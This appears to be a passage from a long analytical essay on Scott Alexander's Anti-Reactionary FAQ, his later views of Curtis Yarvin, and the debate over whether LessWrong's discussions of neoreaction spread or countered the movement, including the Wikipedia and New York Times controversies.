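Alexander's best argument concerns people who cost the state more than they pay in tax. Moldbug had already raised this problem and conceded that a ruler who cared only about profit would gain from killing them. He answered that no government could take office without promising to protect its subjects. But his design was meant to produce a government that did not need its subjects' consent, and such a government has no reason to make the promise or keep it. Moldbug also suggested make-work jobs, private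 guardians for people who couldn't manage alone (he admitted that this reinvented slavery), and sealing the unemployable in virtual-reality pods.

Alexander also did not think the right to leave would solve much. Americans can already move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but very few do so for political reasons, because their jobs, families and friends are where they already live.

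### Race, sex and empire

In the fifth part, Alexander answered the claim that sexual freedom has wrecked marriage. He pointed out that American divorce rates had been falling since about 1980 and that college-educated women divorced about half as often as other women. On empire, he cited research showing that countries grew faster after independence than they had as colonies.

Alexander was more cautious about race. He argued that even if black and white Americans differed in average IQ for genetic reasons, this would not justify the present inequality, because black Americans were still twice as likely to be poor as white Americans with the same IQ, and 250% more likely to be in prison. This argument counts against reactionary policy whether or not the genetic claim is true, but the FAQ contains no direct rebuttal of "human biodiversity", which LessWrong's survey respondents viewed far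 more sympathetically than monarchy.

Alexander ended by praising the reactionaries for being willing to imagine new political systems. He thought they should try theirs on volunteers first.

### Replies and second thoughts

Reactionaries wrote many replies to *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, which now includes a list of them, from More Right, Habitable Worlds and several other blogs. Alexander had read about half of them when he added the list, and he singled out Free Northerner's post on sex and one by Anissimov as well argued. He also removed a Chinese warlord from his list of murderous traditional rulers after a blogger called Jim objected. Moldbug did not respond to the FAQ in detail, which disappointed some LessWrong members who had wanted to see him debate Alexander.

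In March 2014 Alexander put a notice at the top of the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed everything in it. He still thought many of the conclusions were correct, but he called the first part "weaker than it should be" and accepted the complaint that he had treated all reactionaries as if they agreed with Anissimov. He wrote that it needed extensive revision, but that he had more important things to do.

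The complaint about Anissimov most weakens the first two parts, where Alexander was often answering Anissimov's choice of statistics or his enthusiasm for Austria. It hardly affects the fourth, where Alexander quoted Moldbug's proposals at length. The argument about consent is as good as it was in 2013, and so is the point that being hard to remove did not make the Tudors safe. A reactionary could most fairly reject the comparison with Victorian crime and the use of North Korea.

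### Alexander's later view

Some people still considered Alexander a "neoreactionary sympathizer" after the rebuttal. In his October response, he had said that he had strong reactionary sympathies and wrote at such length only against philosophies he respected. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he despaired of ever losing the label, which he thought he had earned just by treating reactionaries with the same respect as everyone else. He acknowledged that fanatics might feel just as neutral.

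Ten years after the rebuttal, Alexander judged in "What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?", on Astral Codex Ten, that the movement had gone nowhere. It had wanted competent elites to rule ordinary people, but Donald Trump then won over the American right by attacking elites. Young people looking for a more daring conservatism joined the alt-right instead. Alexander thought that neoreaction's few good ideas were now better pursued through projects such as campaigns to build more housing and "charter cities", where a country lets a company develop a small area under government supervision. He added that Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Xi Jinping's record in China had made dictators look less competent than they had in 2013, but admitted that a few bad years for autocracy didn't prove much.

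By then Alexander suspected that Yarvin was repackaging his own ideas for the age of Trump. In May 2025 he made the accusation directly in *Moldbug Sold Out*. In his earlier writing as Moldbug, Yarvin had wanted an unelected ruler, a board of directors who could dismiss him, and a patchwork of small states competing for residents. He had warned that without these, autocracy would become worse than democracy. He had also told his followers to avoid protests, lawsuits, journalism and campaign donations, and described fascism as "reaction, but laced with cancerous tumors of democracy". Yarvin was now urging an elected populist to take more power without any of those safeguards.

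Yarvin also argued that well-run companies such as Apple are really monarchies, so a president should have a chief executive's powers. Alexander replied that Apple's chief executive can't steal the shareholders' money because the government would stop him. A national ruler controls the police, so a country needs another way to stop him. Yarvin had understood this when he wrote as Moldbug, which is why he invented the board and the locked weapons.

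Alexander drew 16 tests for a genuine reactionary government from Yarvin's old Moldbug posts and gave the Trump administration a score of zero. The score exaggerates a little, because several tests overlap and one is that reactionary blogs should not attract negative attention. It is good evidence that Yarvin's position has changed, but not that his original plan would have worked. In 2013, Alexander argued that the plan's shareholders and locks would both fail.

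Alexander wrote that he hadn't seen Yarvin explain where he had changed his mind or why the old warnings no longer applied. He considered whether Yarvin secretly disliked Trump and was following his own earlier rule that a good reactionary supports whoever is in power, as when he jokingly endorsed Joe Biden. But Alexander thought it more likely that Yarvin had despaired of the country and compromised his principles for a small chance of getting some of what he wanted.

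## Whether debating reactionaries on LessWrong was a mistake

In late 2014, about a year after Finley's article, a LessWrong user called Capla asked the site's neoreactionaries how they had come to their views. Capla's thread, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* (2014), drew 621 comments, some of them about whether Capla should have asked. Capla had discovered the movement through LessWrong and sought out its followers there because the survey showed that it had some. Yudkowsky had cited the same survey to show how few there were.

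The user Toggle noticed that comments beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber comments by actual neoreactionaries. Toggle thought LessWrong members were strongly drawn to debating a call for "patriarchal racially-stratified monarchy" because few other communities could have that debate at all, and having it reminded them of what was unusual about theirs. Toggle enjoyed reading this material but worried that it would take over, and promised to post no more than one comment a month about it.

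Alexander, whose username on LessWrong was Yvain, agreed that the site might be the wrong place for the question. He described a cycle he called "the Circle of Life". Somebody associates LessWrong with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total". People then come there to discuss neoreaction or to question its followers. These discussions attract attention, so more people make the association and start more discussions. In the end everybody is certain that the site is full of neoreactionaries, and people who want to hurt it can call it racist. He suggested using the neoreactionary blog Xenosystems or the open threads on Slate Star Codex, since he was already "way too tarnished" to escape the association.

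Ten was probably too low, since 29 people chose "neoreactionary" in that year's survey, though he may have meant only those who posted. His argument works with either number. The circle can continue without any new neoreactionaries, as long as more people talk about them. Capla's thread was one example. Another was the 2012 post on why Moldbug was so popular on LessWrong, which presupposed that he was. Yudkowsky complained that it had reached the first page of Google results for Moldbug. The discussions could also mislead members about neoreaction's importance elsewhere. One commenter had hardly heard of it outside LessWrong and thought the site gave a "very false impression" that it mattered.

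Capla thought it was backwards for a community to restrict what it talked about because of what outsiders might think, and compared this to setting up a police state to protect constitutional freedoms. A user called ChristianKl replied that online communities don't guarantee free speech, that members vote on which threads belong, and that the members' wishes mattered as well as the site's reputation. Capla admitted that the analogy was poor and that barely half the votes on the post were positive, but still argued that if LessWrong was valuable because people could explore ideas there that they couldn't explore elsewhere, a good reputation gained by giving that up would be worth less. ChristianKl answered that the site's stated purpose was something else.

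Prismattic, another user, had a more practical argument for debate. Neoreactionaries already used LessWrong's jargon, so outsiders might confuse the two groups whatever LessWrong did. Prismattic wanted outsiders to see LessWrong as a place where people discussed and sometimes criticised neoreaction, rather than one that merely sounded neoreactionary. When another member suggested dismissing neoreaction like creationism, Prismattic replied that other people had debated creationism exhaustively long before LessWrong existed, but someone still had to do this for a new set of bad ideas. That is a good reason for writing the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, but a weaker one for holding another long discussion a year after Alexander had published it.

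### Whether the debates won converts

Sandifer raises a more serious objection than bad publicity. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a post on a blog that is also very critical of Alexander, quotes her argument that white supremacists routinely exploit the rationalists' tolerance for pseudoscience about race. She calls the community around Alexander's blog "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment" and says he can't plausibly claim not to know this. She allows that he may be the innocent speculator he appears to be, but doesn't think this changes the effect. She also warns that anyone who writes about him without making these points will probably help the recruiters by sending them readers. Her warning is close to Alexander's own theory about attention, though he was worried about LessWrong's reputation rather than what happens to the readers.

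Sandifer gives no figures in that passage, but Capla's thread contains at least one example. A commenter had read about "human biodiversity" first and could find nobody to discuss it with sensibly, since conservatives seemed clueless and libertarians' answers were unsatisfying. Then someone on LessWrong linked to Moldbug, whose account of progressive institutions explained why the subject was taboo. The link did win Moldbug a follower, though one who already believed the racial part and who gave up the idea of corporate government after toying with it for a while. Another reader found Moldbug's attack on modern society very convincing and recommended it to others, but thought he did "an awful job" of justifying his alternative.

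A little evidence also suggests that debate put people off. One sympathiser recalled that the FAQ had kept them away from neoreaction for a time, although they were more impressed than they expected when they eventually read further. Readers whom the FAQ had put off for good had no reason to answer a question addressed to neoreactionaries, so Capla's thread was much more likely to turn up converts than people who had lost interest. The thread can show that recruitment happened, but not whether the debates attracted more people to the movement than they put off.

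The voting system may have made neoreactionary ideas look more respectable than members intended. One user had upvoted a neoreactionary's answer for its clarity while disagreeing with its politics, and would have done the same for a clear answer from a "social justice warrior". A visitor could easily have mistaken the score for agreement.

Many reactionaries did not find LessWrong welcoming. The sympathiser who said they had left because it was a bad place for politically incorrect views also criticised the site's slogan, "politics is the mind-killer". They said it kept the peace but left members unable to correct their political biases.

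The pressure on neoreactionaries seems to have come mainly from votes and the custom of avoiding politics. The blogger TracingWoodgrains writes in *Reliable Sources*, an essay about the Wikipedia editor David Gerard, that Yudkowsky favoured the stricter approach of blocking neoreactionaries, deleting their comments and avoiding arguments with them. The wiki article *Neoreactionary movement* says they left because he repudiated them, and that many moved to the comments on Alexander's blog. His repudiation can't explain every departure, because it cited the FAQ, published in October 2013, and a commenter in another LessWrong thread, *NRx vs Prog Assumptions*, named three reactionary users who had last commented in 2012.

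The same commenter was answering a half-joking suggestion that Alexander was to blame for attaching neoreaction to LessWrong. Moldbug had been commenting on Overcoming Bias years before Alexander wrote about him, which weakens the suggestion. But Alexander's advice to take the subject to Slate Star Codex might have protected LessWrong's name only by moving the problem to his own blog, which critics regarded as part of the same community anyway.

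### Wikipedia and Breitbart

The Circle of Life does not fully explain why the association persisted after members stopped discussing neoreaction. TracingWoodgrains argues that Gerard kept it alive on Wikipedia. Gerard had written more than three thousand comments on LessWrong before turning against it. Wikipedia's editors must support their claims with "reliable sources", and TechCrunch counted as one, so even Finley's single sentence about LessWrong was useful there. TracingWoodgrains thinks the sentence was accurate and the article excellent, and objects only to how Gerard used it.

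For years, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said only that articles about neoreactionaries had mentioned the site. According to TracingWoodgrains, in 2016 Gerard stopped another editor from removing the reference and then from listing the site's more common topics beside it. He added a survey result showing that fewer than 2% of members were neoreactionaries, but later deleted it and gave neoreaction its own section. Gerard had helped research and edit Sandifer's book on neoreaction, and one of the new sources was an essay about that book. In 2019 an editor deleted the section, complaining that its sources had taken the claim from earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or from RationalWiki, where Gerard was also active, but the section was restored.

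This process is also circular, but it doesn't require anyone at LessWrong to say anything. A journalist repeats the claim from the encyclopedia, and an editor then cites the journalist as independent evidence. TracingWoodgrains suspects that the German newspaper FAZ picked up the claim this way, but the newspaper no longer had the notes for its article, so this remains a guess.

Gerard also cited a 2016 Breitbart article in which Milo Yiannopoulos and Allum Bokhari traced neoreaction to debates on LessWrong. That is wrong, since Moldbug's blog was two years older than the forum. When LessWrong members discussed the article, one predicted gloomily that Wikipedia would use it as a reliable source. Yiannopoulos later told TracingWoodgrains that he didn't recall the context.

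The Breitbart article was friendly to the neoreactionaries, so hostility to LessWrong can't be the only reason the story spread. One member pointed out that the story suited both sides. The fringe movement could benefit from the rationalists' reputation for cleverness, and its opponents could treat two groups they disliked as one.

TracingWoodgrains admits to strong opinions about all this, and Gerard declined to comment. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so readers can check what Gerard changed and when, but his motives are harder to establish. The essay is also consistent with much of Alexander's theory, since Gerard formed his opinion of LessWrong as a regular there in the years when reactionaries were posting. Most likely, discussion on the site helped create the association with neoreaction, and people who no longer took part in the discussion did much to preserve it.

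A commenter on the essay thought it understated the link. The commenter wrote that even if the two groups had once been distinct, they no longer seemed to be, and that the connection was no longer purely online. The example given was the afterparty Yarvin held around Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists. The party is poor evidence about LessWrong in 2013, but it shows that a decade later the association was based on more than a Wikipedia page.

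### The New York Times article

In 2020 Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, began work on an article about Slate Star Codex and told Alexander that it would use his real name. Alexander was worried about his psychiatric patients and his safety, and deleted the blog in protest. More than 7,500 people signed a petition supporting him. He left his job, published his name himself and started blogging again shortly before The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021) appeared in February 2021. It reported that Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist who studies social networks, was concerned that the blog was one of several communities letting extremist views into the influential tech world.

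The article also discussed Finley's TechCrunch piece. According to the passage Boing Boing quotes, Srinivasan and Yarvin exchanged emails about the piece, and Srinivasan said they couldn't let that kind of story gain traction. Srinivasan was as worried about publicity as Alexander would be a year later, but he proposed frightening a journalist, while Alexander only asked people to change the subject.

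In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander answered four of the newspaper's criticisms, two of them about his links to the right. The Times had written that he "aligned himself with Charles Murray", co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and had mentioned Murray's views on race and IQ. Alexander replied that his post agreed with Murray about a guaranteed basic income for poor people. The paragraph he reproduces supports him, and the Times' wording would mislead most readers. On his links to Peter Thiel and other right-wing figures, he said he had met Thiel once, for about two sentences, had never met the others, and had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of them. He believed the newspaper was punishing him for objecting to its plans, but his evidence was a warning from unnamed people who he said were "in the know".

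Gerard, one of the rationalists' most persistent critics, had been one of Metz's sources. TracingWoodgrains quotes him boasting about how much material he had sent and saying that the result was "good enough", though not the article he had wanted. He had therefore helped to shape an article that other people could cite.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted more of the charge than Alexander did. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), he took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, and called it "100% correct" in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. He judged the benefit worth the risk. This is Capla's position, except that Aaronson admits the risk. He did not try to measure either the risk or the benefit. His argument also doesn't show that every discussion is worth having, since LessWrong could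 have taught people to question received opinion without a 621-comment thread on monarchy.

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubted that the harm had happened. In *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, he pointed out that tech companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol. After years of Slate Star Codex, he wrote, the supposed rightward influence "has yet to show up in the data". This is good evidence that the blog had not converted the industry by 2021, but it is a weaker reply to Horta Ribeiro, because a few powerful readers could pick up extreme ideas without changing how their companies behaved in public.

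### The 2014 email

Also in 2021, an acquaintance of Alexander's published a private email from him dated 20 February 2014, believing that he had not been honest about his relationship to neoreaction. segyges's *The Scott Alexander Email* reproduces it with hostile commentary. In the email, Alexander tries to persuade the acquaintance that reading neoreactionaries isn't a waste of his time. He says they are "almost the only people discussing" certain problems he considers important, including some about race, and admits that he is bound to confuse their insights with things he merely learned about through them. He asks the acquaintance never to repeat part of the email. A blogger who later asked Alexander whether it was authentic got no comment, and knew of no denial.

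Alexander had already said publicly that he had reactionary sympathies, so the email mainly shows which ideas he thought were worth the trouble. It also shows him acting on his worry about LessWrong's reputation several months before he described the Circle of Life. He says he downvoted a comment on the site about political bias in universities because he didn't want it there, even though he thought it was "correct and important". If other members voted this way, a low score is no better a guide to what they believed than a high one.

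### Second thoughts

A decade after the FAQ, Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten whether writing it had been worth it and tentatively concluded that it had not. The movement's supporters assumed he liked neoreaction because he engaged with it, and they filled his comments for years. Its enemies assumed the same and tried to get him cancelled. This is strong evidence of how engaging with neoreaction hurt him, but he didn't try to estimate how many readers he had talked out of it. His conclusion also depended on his belief that the movement had gone nowhere, which made a long rebuttal look unnecessary. In May 2025 he published *Moldbug Sold Out*, so by then he evidently thought Yarvin was worth arguing with again.

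Other people in and around the community returned to the question in 2025, after Trump took office again. Early that year, a writer on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom are also rationalists, discussed one of Elon Musk's engineers, who had named Yudkowsky's collected essays as the book that influenced him most. The writer wrote that Yarvin had "apparently converted some rationalists to his cause" and wished they had put as much effort into steelmanning the left. The writer didn't say how many had converted, and liking Yudkowsky's essays doesn't make the engineer a follower of Yarvin.

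Later, LessWrong members argued over whether the community had moved to the right. One claimed that rationalists were "becoming right wing", pointing to more frequent links to right-wing writers and growing distrust of government, but withdrew the claim after another member said the share of liberals in the surveys had stayed about the same. A third remembered a "reasonable amount" of discussion of Moldbug and other neoreactionaries in the site's early days, along with an undercurrent of talk about race and IQ. This recollection is closer to Sandifer's description of the old LessWrong than to Yudkowsky's.

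The member who had raised the question then suggested a smaller change, perhaps from 15% right-wing to 20% over ten years. The reply was that a shift of that size hardly needed explaining. In samples as large as the 2012 and 2023 surveys, a five-point difference would be about 2.5 standard errors, so sampling error alone would rarely produce it. But turnover in membership over a decade could easily move the figure by five points, even if reading about Moldbug changed nobody's mind.
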